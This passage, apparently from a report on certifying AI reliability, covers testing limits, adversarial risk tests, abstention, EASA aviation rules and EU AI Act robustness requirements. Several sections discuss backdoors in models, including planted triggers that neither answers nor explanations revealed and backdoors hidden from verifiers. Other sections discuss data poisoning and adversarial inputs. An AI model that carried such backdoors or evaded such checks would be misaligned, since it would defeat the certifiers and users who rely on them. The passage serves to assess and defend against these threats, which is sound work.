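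Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Under their assumptions, someone with no prior opinion who sees a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure should put its probability of surviving another *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

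They did not consider the target itself absurd. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a rate of one failure per billion hours gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure over 30 years. But they noted that the aviation requirement excludes software faults. Levy and Perl have therefore borrowed a limit that aviation did not apply to software.

One way around the limits of testing is to use prior evidence, such as a company's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after *n* successes in *n* projects, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes that is 95 per cent, which is encouraging but far from a billion to one. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

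Redundancy helps less than it appears to when a camera and a radar share a blind spot, like reviewers who all check the same outdated target entry. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and a tenth of those the camera misses are children behind parked cars whom the radar can't detect either. Both will then miss one in 100,000, instead of the one in 100 million expected if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program, written by different programmers, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others for everyone. A camera and a radar work differently enough that redundancy is still worth having, but the developer has to measure how often both fail together.

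Simulation is a better answer for braking than for flight control. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives an input, if they can run each test quickly. Emergency encounters are rare, and 100 computers that each simulate one every ten seconds would finish 4.6 million in under six days. But the simulated streets must resemble real ones. If one encounter in 100,000 involves someone carrying a ladder, and the simulator contains no ladders, the system could pass every test yet fail all of those encounters, which would put its failure rate at ten times the limit.

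Staged use avoids that problem by collecting evidence on real roads. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software is in operation. If a maker installed the braking system in 1,000 cars that each drove for an hour a day, a year without failures would show, with 99 per cent confidence, a failure rate below one in about 79,000 hours. A million cars would need 12.6 years without failures to show a rate below one in a billion hours. The early drivers and pedestrians bear most of the risk, and a software update may restart the count of failure-free hours. The maker could reduce the risk by first running the system silently, as the Boston hospitals did with their sepsis model, and checking whether it would have braked when the driver did.

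Even with these replies, one in a billion is not a realistic condition for approval before launch. An authority could sensibly set the limit at one in 10,000 or 100,000 encounters at first and tighten it as evidence accumulates. That would keep the two stages of Levy and Perl's proposal, with a limit that can be tested.

### PROSAC and attacks

RoMA deliberately leaves out attackers. *PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for attacks, again with a limit fixed in advance. It defines a model as (α, ζ)-safe against a given attack if the test has at most a probability ζ of declaring the model's risk below α when the risk is actually higher.

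The tester draws labelled images at random from the population of interest, keeping them separate from the training data, and attacks each one. Suppose α is 10 per cent, ζ is 1 per cent, and the attack succeeds on 70 of 1,000 images. A model with a true risk of 10 per cent would do that well less than once in 1,000 tests, so the tester can declare the tested model safe. If the attack succeeded on 90 images, the tester couldn't declare it safe, because a model with a 10 per cent risk would do that well about one time in six, far more often than ζ allows. Many attacks have settings, such as the size of each step in the search. The model must pass at every permitted setting, because the defender can't choose which one the attacker uses. A search algorithm looks for the setting most harmful to the model without trying them all.

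Randomized smoothing guarantees that the model's answer for one image will stay the same under every change within a set distance of the original. PROSAC instead estimates the risk across a whole population of images, but only for the attacks that the tester ran. Liu and colleagues used three known attacks, each with a fixed limit on the size of the change. The guarantee does not cover better attacks invented later, and the history of broken defences suggests that someone will invent one.

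PROSAC also does not count ordinary errors. An attack counts as successful only if the model classified the original image correctly, so a model that got every image wrong would have a risk of zero. A certifier can easily fix this by counting every wrong answer under attack, whether or not the attack caused it.

### Certifying when to abstain

A system may be safer if it can recognise conditions it can't handle and decline to answer. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes certifying a "competence envelope", the range of conditions in which both a model's answers and its explanations are reliable enough. The certificate also prescribes whether to answer, abstain, pass the case to a person, or switch to a simpler system, and the model must not answer outside the envelope.

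The check on answers uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. For each of 999 examples with known answers, the developer records how unlikely the correct answer was according to the model. The developer then sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the 900th as the cut-off. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose value is at or below the cut-off. The set will contain the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the model, provided that the data are exchangeable.

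Exchangeability means that the 1,000 cases, including the new one, would be equally probable in any order. The new case is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 900. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable. Calibrating a braking system in summer and using it in the first snow violates the assumption, because the season determines that the snowy images come last. Even when the assumption holds, the 90 per cent is an average over all cases, and most of the misses could involve people walking at night.

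Shakhovska and colleagues tested the idea on messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine, where a model predicted which messages people would forward most. The share of sets that contained the correct answer fell from 93 per cent in January to 82 per cent in May as the news changed. The guarantee can allow for limited, known shifts in the data, but not for arbitrary ones.

They also tested abstention directly. When the model answered only the 70 per cent of messages that a monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 29 to 23 per cent. For every 1,000 messages, a person would have to handle 300, including about 129 that the model would have got wrong. The model would still get about 161 of the other 700 wrong. The improvement is useful, but this experimental result does not guarantee that the next month's error rate will be as low.

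Their main theorem shows that two models can give identical answers on all the data used for certification but behave differently when an input contains a feature absent from those data, such as a backdoor's trigger. No statistic based on those answers can tell the two models apart, which is a strong objection to purely black-box certificates. Shakhovska and colleagues therefore also check whether the features that drive the model's answers have changed. This check requires access to the model's internals.

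Their evidence for this remedy is weaker than the theorem. When they planted a trigger in the Telegram model, their measure of change rose from 0.10 to 0.18, still under the 0.20 limit they had used for the same data. In a small language model, a planted trigger worked almost every time, but neither the answers nor the explanations revealed it on clean text.

Abstention suits decision support because a person can take over, as long as the software doesn't hand over too many cases, but it is much harder to use in a car. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 14 metres in a second, so abstaining when a pedestrian steps out amounts to not braking. The system would have to detect snow or glare earlier and either slow the car down or rely on radar, and the developer would have to test that fallback too. The authority would also need to limit the share of driving time the system may spend abstaining.

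## Europe's draft aviation rules for AI assistants

Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that regulators can set measurable safety limits for very complex systems. But aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours excludes software faults. Authorities mainly check how engineers developed and tested the software, and neural networks don't fit this method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, is therefore writing new rules for AI, starting with systems that assist people.

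### Why the usual approval method fails

Engineers work out what would happen if each aircraft function failed. The worst consequence determines the software's assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. Under DO-178C, the international standard for airborne software, the developer links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

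Suppose the software must warn the crew if the aircraft descends below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the altitude with 1,000, and the tests at 990 and 1,010 feet. Testers also record which parts of the code run as they test all the requirements. If some part never runs, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements.

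Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither check works for a neural network. Nobody can identify which internal settings implement a particular requirement. Every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage, and engineers can no longer use the coverage figure to find missing tests.

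*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives another reason, which is that DO-178C assumes software always gives the same output for the same input. This reason is weaker, because a network that has finished training normally does that too. But it can be consistently wrong in situations that no requirement or training example described.

### Levels of AI

EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, sorts AI into levels according to how it shares work with people. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the finer divisions. The examples here are invented, and show how one collision-avoidance network could fall under almost any level:

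| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information that has no link to a decision | Sorts old radar data |
| 1A | Gives a person information | Highlights an approaching aircraft |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Recommends a left turn |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person, who directs it | Flies the turn once the pilot accepts it |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person, who supervises it | Flies the turn and replans the route with the pilot |
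| 3A | Decides, but a person can override it | Turns unless someone intervenes |
| 3B | Decides, and nobody can override it | Turns regardless |

EASA classes decision support as Level 1. The levels are based on how much authority the AI has, so EASA also considers how much harm a failure could do. A wrong recommendation to turn left seconds before a collision is far more dangerous than a wrong recommendation about cruise altitude, although both are Level 1B.

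### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation engineers draw conventional development as a V, working down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of the parts and of the whole. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which turns the diagram into a W. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency's early reasoning that the assurance process should shift towards the data and the learning process. EASA calls the result learning assurance. It is meant to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process.

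The guidance is in a concept paper, whose second issue EASA published in March 2024. It runs to 283 pages and is not binding. In outline, the steps are:

| Step | The developer's task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Describe the users, their tasks and the conditions of use, then the conditions for the network itself | Scenarios, including some outside the limits, and a table of permitted values |
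| Data requirements | Define how complete, accurate and well labelled the data must be | Records of where the data came from, and checks for gaps and bias |
| Training | Choose the type of network and the performance measures, then train it before use | A record linking the finished network to its data, software and settings |
| Generalisation and robustness | Test on independent data and on disturbed inputs | Error rates, a bound on errors for unseen inputs, and stability results |
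| Implementation | Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer | Proof or tests that the conversion did not make it worse |
| Independent verification | Have other people check the data, the network and the installed system | Their findings, including which parts of the domain the tests covered |

The implementation step addresses the rounding problem that let researchers hide backdoors from verifiers. A maker that later changes the aircraft's computer has to work out which evidence is still valid.

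### A domain for a collision-avoidance network

EASA requires developers to specify an operational domain but doesn't prescribe a format. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They tried their method on PYCASX, a research system based on the ACAS X family. PYCASX has one network for vertical advice and another for turns.

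They first described the conditions for the whole system, such as altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and no bad weather, and then derived a narrower table for each network. The turning network, for example, needs the distance to the other aircraft but not the altitude. Both aircraft can fly at up to 600 knots, so two flying towards each other can close at about 2,025 feet a second. The network looks 60 seconds ahead, so the maximum distance in the table is roughly 122,000 feet.

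The table also lists the source of each value, such as GPS or ADS-B (a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its position). Another column is for each value's statistical distribution, which helps detect distribution shift, but most of it is still blank because nobody has collected the final data.

A tester could derive these tests from the table for the turning network:

| Condition | Permitted value | Test |
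|---|---|---|
| Direction of the other aircraft | −180 to 180 degrees | Positions on either side of directly behind, where the angle jumps |
| Speed of each aircraft | 0 to 600 knots | Every mix of speeds, especially a slow aircraft and a fast intruder |
| Turn the aircraft can manage | At least 3 degrees a second | Measured turns at different speeds |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds | Simulator trials with pilots |
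| GPS error | None | Recorded errors, and jammed or falsified signals |
| Type of the other aircraft | Aeroplane | Encounters with helicopters, to see whether the system recognises that they are outside its domain |

The most serious weakness is the assumption that pilots react in zero seconds. Werner and colleagues say pilots check that a manoeuvre is safe before carrying it out, which takes time. They chose zero to match earlier research, and acknowledge that the system can warn pilots early enough only if it allows for the delay. They also assume perfect GPS because large errors are uncommon at altitude. That may be reasonable for accidents, but it doesn't cover an attacker who falsifies the signal.

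The format also treats every combination of permitted values as part of the domain. The table permits a speed of 600 knots and a turn of 3 degrees a second, which together require a sideways acceleration of about 1.65 *g* and a bank of almost 60 degrees. It also limits horizontal acceleration to 1.5 *g*, so its limits are inconsistent if this one covers turns. Werner and colleagues accept that their format can't express conditions that link several values, and suggest translating the table into a formal language so that software can check it for consistency.

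PYCASX's neural networks, like those for ACAS Xu, replace a large table of advisories. A further safeguard, called a Safety Net, is a small extra table that stores the right advisory wherever a network gets one wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents this as a way to certify neural networks. The method suits collision avoidance very well, but it needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for a system that detects runways with a camera.

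### What MLEAP was supposed to solve

The hardest step is to show that a network will perform well on inputs it has never seen. EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find practical methods for this in a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA (2024) reports that they studied data representativeness, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness, and assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples. They also turned the W-shaped process into a practical sequence of development steps. EASA used early findings in its 2024 guidance, but all three topics still present difficulties.

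For generalisation, EASA asks for a numerical bound on the gap between measured and true performance. A developer might hope to get one from the training data. But training picks the network that fits those data best, so its error rate there is too optimistic. The simplest correction counts all the networks that training could have produced. To keep the gap below *t* for all *N* of them, with 99 per cent confidence, the number of examples must be at least

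*n* = (ln *N* + ln 100) / (2*t*²)

A network the size of an ACAS Xu prototype has about 13,000 settings. If each takes up 32 bits, the number of possible networks, *N*, is 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, and ln *N* is about 288,000. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the developer would need 1.4 billion examples. This is the crudest bound of its kind, but it shows why such guarantees can be useless. With a test set that played no part in training, *N* is 1 and Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 23,000 examples. This advantage gradually disappears if the developer keeps adjusting the network in response to the test results, which is a good reason to have someone else hold the test set.

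To assess whether data are representative, EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking each one for data and stable behaviour, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). The table for the PYCASX turning network includes eight conditions that vary continuously. Dividing each into ten intervals would give 100 million boxes. At 300 failure-free runs per box, enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, covering every box would take 30 billion runs, or almost a year at 1,000 a second. At ten intervals per pixel, an image with only 100 pixels would produce 10¹⁰⁰ boxes. Developers of camera systems can instead divide up conditions such as daylight and weather, but each box then contains a huge variety of images.

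Robustness tools have a similar limitation, since the verifiers that settle every standard ACAS Xu problem still struggle with many larger image networks.

MLEAP's own domain for ACAS Xu had only six conditions, without units or distributions. Werner and colleagues argue that it doesn't meet EASA's requirements and would allow helicopters into the data. They interpret its speed limit of 1,200 as feet per minute, or about 14 miles per hour. Bak and Tran's study of the prototype gives the same limit in feet per second, or 818 miles per hour, so even specialists apparently misread the limit because its units were missing.

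### The rules as they stand

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA told Halldale that the draft limits how critical AI systems may be and bars safety-related ones from continuing to learn while in use.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post on a drone website, reports that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and bases the required assurance on the severity of the hazard. If that is accurate, the draft allows more than EASA's earlier plan, which excluded the top two software levels. The rarest category of hazard in the draft occurs less than once in a billion operating hours. Testing before launch can't establish such a rate for a network, so an applicant would have to rely on other evidence,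 such as an independent backup.

In June, EASA (2026) also proposed a third issue of its concept paper. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August.

A second rule proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that it was still to come. The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

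The industry standard that should supply much of the missing detail is also late. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing it under two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still a draft on 2 October, and the new target was 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only software levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

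This work covers attacks in less detail than errors. EASA's 2024 concept paper has about three pages on information security and 38 on learning assurance. EUROCAE's WG-114 lists a separate report on information security, also due at the end of 2026. Until it appears, an applicant who follows the draft standard could still have little guidance on falsified position signals.

### The American approach

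The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual products. An applicant proposes how to show that its AI is safe, and the FAA records what it accepts in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a small network that recommends cruise altitudes. Because the pilot decides, a wrong recommendation would waste fuel but probably not endanger anyone, and the function is therefore level D. Collins described the network's design and domain, its training data, and test results. The resulting issue paper sets out the kind of evidence the FAA will accept, which is a smaller step than approving a finished product.

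Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder. One of them works for Collins, so their view is hardly neutral, but a low-risk function seems a sensible place to start. The project provides little evidence about how the FAA would judge a collision-avoidance network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research up to September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications confidently.

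The FAA has also criticised ED-324 for concentrating on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input does, and then show that the installed system meets them. This objection is strong because a developer could document every step of the W perfectly and still produce a network that gives bad advice. But a certifier should ask for training records as well as tests of the finished network, because the records might reveal a backdoor or a rare gap in the data that the tests can miss.

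Makers worry most about needing two different approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make AI too expensive to use in aircraft, and recommend joint trial projects and mutual recognition.

### Pilots and monitoring

EASA warns in a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The agency expects applicants to show that alerts, explanations, training and the means to override the AI will work in normal and abnormal conditions. At Levels 1 and 2, the system has to explain its output well enough, and early enough, for the person to use it.

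An explanation helps more when the pilot has time to consider it. A pilot can spend several minutes considering why the software recommends a higher cruise altitude, but not why it recommends an immediate turn. For urgent advice, simulator trials with planted errors would be more informative than a well-designed explanation. Testers could measure how often pilots follow wrong advice and how long they take to follow correct advice. The measured response time should then replace the zero in the operational domain.

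After approval, the operator has to monitor the system. EASA told Halldale that organisations will need measurable performance indicators and records that investigators can trace. Retraining has to happen outside normal operations, and the new version has to follow a controlled change process. Monitoring should also reveal when inputs leave the operational domain. A simple check on each value would catch an aircraft flying at 700 knots, but it would miss a fake aircraft that an attacker had given a speed of 400 knots, well within the limits.

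The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers, and considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand how it processes its inputs. Taken literally, the latter requirement would rule out most neural networks even at Level 1. The association's objection is more persuasive for Level 2, where the AI can act automatically and the pilot has to notice its mistakes in time. According to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

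Werner and colleagues found EASA's definitions ambiguous and had to choose between interpretations. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* criticises both the 2025 proposal and ED-324 for lacking a criterion to show that the governing documents are complete. No criterion could list every condition that developers might overlook, but EASA could require developers to justify leaving out a condition or setting it to zero, and to name the test that would prove them wrong.

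## Robustness under the EU AI Act

Aviation has a specialist agency that examines new systems before airlines can use them. Most other decision support in the EU comes under the AI Act, a general law that requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. For many of these systems, the company that sells the software decides whether it meets the requirements. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

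### Which systems are high-risk

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU law requires an outside body to check. A ward alert that needs such a check as a medical device would qualify. The second is that the system's purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement. The Act leaves the requirements for aircraft to aviation law. It does not cover purely military systems, so a European army could use software like Maven without meeting any of the Act's requirements.

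The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision, because human involvement can't change what the system is for.

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 sickness benefit claims a month and can inspect 500 of them. A tool ranks the claims by how likely they are to contain an error or fraud, and staff inspect the top 500. The tool never refuses a claim. The Commission's draft treats a very similar tool, which flags claims for investigation, as high-risk. A case handler decides whether a flagged claim is fraudulent, but the flag can delay or suspend someone's payment and may lead to a refusal.

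Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk class if they don't materially influence decisions. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) has to show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment.

The draft limits the exemption for preparatory tasks to general background information and excludes any evaluation of the particular case, so the ranking tool is unlikely to qualify even though it runs before anyone opens the file. The draft also says that scoring or ranking is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task. In any case, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a tool that predicts who has made a false claim almost certainly profiles people.

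The Commission's other examples show where it draws the line:

| Tool for a benefits office | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The case handler must still review the relevant information |
| Translates claims | Exempt | Translation is necessary but doesn't settle who is eligible |
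| Finds the relevant laws and internal guidelines | Probably exempt | It doesn't evaluate the case |
| Sends each claim to the right office | Not on the list | It doesn't evaluate eligibility |

The exemption for summaries seems too generous. A language model that condenses a 30-page medical report can leave out the one sentence that supports the claim, and a case handler with 40 files to finish may never open the original. The Commission relies on the handler's review, which automation bias weakens. Because an exempt system doesn't have to meet the Act's robustness requirements, its provider doesn't have to measure how often its summaries leave out such evidence.

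Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. They can't avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into several harmless-looking modules, because the draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

### Article 15, clause by clause

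The robustness requirements are in *Article 15*. In the European Commission's text, the first clause requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The benefits tool would therefore have to keep working when a recession brings in claimants unlike those in its training data. The second clause requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but doesn't supply any.

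Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and the "relevant" accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but it does not specify which metrics are relevant. The choice can change which tool looks better. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 claims contain an error or fraud. A tool that clears every claim catches none of these, yet it classifies 97 per cent of claims correctly. A tool that flags 500 claims, 150 of them correctly, scores only 95 per cent, because it flags 350 good claims and misses 150 bad ones. The benefits office would learn more from the share of bad claims that the tool catches (50 per cent) and the share of flags that are correct (30 per cent).

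The next clause requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. It therefore covers some accidents as well as errors. For example, if the data link to the tax office fails, the tool should not treat missing income data as zero income and move honest claims up the list. The clause mentions backups and fail-safe plans as options, so the provider could design the tool to pass claims to staff unranked until the link works again.

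The same clause covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release learns from the effects of its own biased output. Suppose two districts, north and south, each send in 5,000 claims a month, and 3 per cent of the claims in each are bad. The tool sends inspectors to 400 claims in the north and 100 in the south, and within each district it picks no better than chance. The inspectors find 12 bad claims in the north and 3 in the south. If the tool counts every uninspected claim as honest, it learns that northern claims are four times as risky and sends even more inspectors there.

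The provider must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and address any loops that remain. It could reserve 50 of the 500 inspections for claims drawn at random, which would give the tool an unbiased sample to learn from. It is less clear whether the clause applies if the provider retrains the tool once a year at its own offices, although this retraining would create the same loop.

The last clause deals with attacks. Systems must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to several specific threats. The examples here are invented:

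| Threat in Article 15 | Example for the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A fraud ring files hundreds of honest claims through one employer, so the tool learns to trust that employer |
| Model poisoning | The provider builds on a ready-made model that contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples | A claimant rewords a false claim until it gets a low score |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone queries the tool repeatedly to reconstruct other people's health records |
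| Model flaws | The tool gives a low score to any claim without a postcode |

This is a good list, and a provider can't deal with it by installing a firewall. But "unauthorised third parties" doesn't fit some likely attackers well. A claimant is entitled to submit a claim, and an official who sells advice on how to get a low score has a legitimate password.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, adds a reference to a simpler way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A system counts as meeting them if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, but only as far as the maker's declaration under that law covers them. A declaration that dealt only with passwords and software updates would not cover poisoned training data.

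### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 mostly lets the provider decide two of the four parts of a testable robustness claim, the condition and the criterion for passing. It doesn't specify how many missing fields the benefits tool must tolerate, what an attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets, or what failure rate is acceptable. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the three terms in Article 15's title. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

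The vague wording could reward weak tests. Suppose one provider tries a few clumsy attacks on its tool and reports that none worked. A competitor hires specialists, gives them full access and 200 attempts per claim, and reports that they succeeded on 20 per cent of claims. Both could describe their level of security as appropriate. The competitor's result looks worse, but it is based on much better evidence, and its tool may well be safer.

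### Who checks the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* describes two procedures. In internal control, the provider checks its own system and paperwork against the requirements. In the other procedure, a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task, does the checking. The type of system determines the procedure:

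| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Benefits ranking, credit scoring, recruitment and most other Annex III uses | Internal control |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider chooses |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | Notified body |
| Medical devices and many other regulated products | The existing procedure for that product, with the AI requirements added |

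If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs the second procedure, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

The Act requires an outside check of biometric systems when standards are lacking. But the benefits tool's provider does its own assessment, even if no standard explains how. The provider could hire an outside tester or seek a voluntary certificate, but the Act doesn't require either.

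Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. This is mostly a review of documents, but the body can demand further tests, run its own if the provider's are inadequate, and inspect the trained model as a last resort. A good notified body could therefore discover that a provider had tested only weak attacks.

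According to the compliance website AgentCertified, the provider completes internal control by issuing a declaration of conformity and attaching the CE mark. On the benefits tool, the mark is the provider's own declaration that it considers the requirements met, not a third-party certificate. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so buyers can check whether anyone outside the company examined the system.

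### Who is responsible

Signing the declaration makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirements. Compensation for victims mostly falls under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. It would probably help a patient injured by a faulty ward alert. A claimant whose sickness benefit stopped for three months would instead have to appeal against the office's decision or rely on national law.

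Responsibility can also move to the customer. If the benefits office turns a general-purpose chatbot into a ranking tool, the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The Omnibus requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But the supplier is exempt from these duties if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A benefits office should check the licence for such a statement before it starts building.

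### Changes, monitoring and fines

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider described them in advance in the technical documentation. This resembles the change control plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices. A provider could specify that the benefits tool may update its weights every month as long as it still catches half of the bad claims. Under the Act, the provider chooses this limit.

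Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets providers tailor their plans but may make the results harder for authorities to compare. For example, if one provider counts every flag that an inspector rejected and another counts only formal complaints, the second provider's tool will appear better.

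myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 15 as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. A company with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face at most €3 million if it qualifies as a small mid-cap and €15 million if it doesn't. Before imposing a fine, an authority would have to show that the tool's robustness was not "appropriate", which will be difficult without an agreed measure.

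### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that measure. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and companies don't have to use them. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference.

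The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on providers' quality management systems, appeared in October 2026. The rest, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development.

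A quality management standard can't establish whether the benefits tool flags the right people. For Article 15, the standards would have to specify which disturbances to try for each type of system, how strong the attackers must be, and how many test cases are enough. Even then, they could describe how to measure a failure rate without setting a maximum.

International standards already exist for part of this work. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, lists two ISO/IEC 24029 documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives background on existing assessment methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal verification methods. KIOS marks both as not harmonised, so following them creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

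Part 2 could still be very useful for the benefits tool, because a network that reads 40 numbers from a form is much easier to verify than one that reads a photograph. A provider might prove that changing the declared rent by €10 never moves a claim's score by more than one point. As with any robustness guarantee, the score itself could still be wrong.

For attacks, KIOS also lists a 2024 report on security testing from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. The report, which is not a harmonised standard either, covers how to generate test cases, judge whether an attack has succeeded and decide when to stop testing. It also warns that testing needs to cover a model's integration with other components as well as the model itself.

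### When the requirements apply

Late standards were one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. Another was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the changes were in force. The current dates are:

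| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the high-risk requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III systems, such as the benefits tool (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

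Older systems in private use have no final deadline for meeting Article 15. If a lender buys the first copy of a credit-scoring tool in November 2027, the provider can keep selling the same model for years without complying, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies the cost of reassessing products already on the market, but it also gives them a reason not to improve an ageing model, even when distribution shift has made its scores less accurate. How strongly the rule discourages improvements will depend largely on whether authorities consider retraining a significant design change.

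### The dispute over self-assessment

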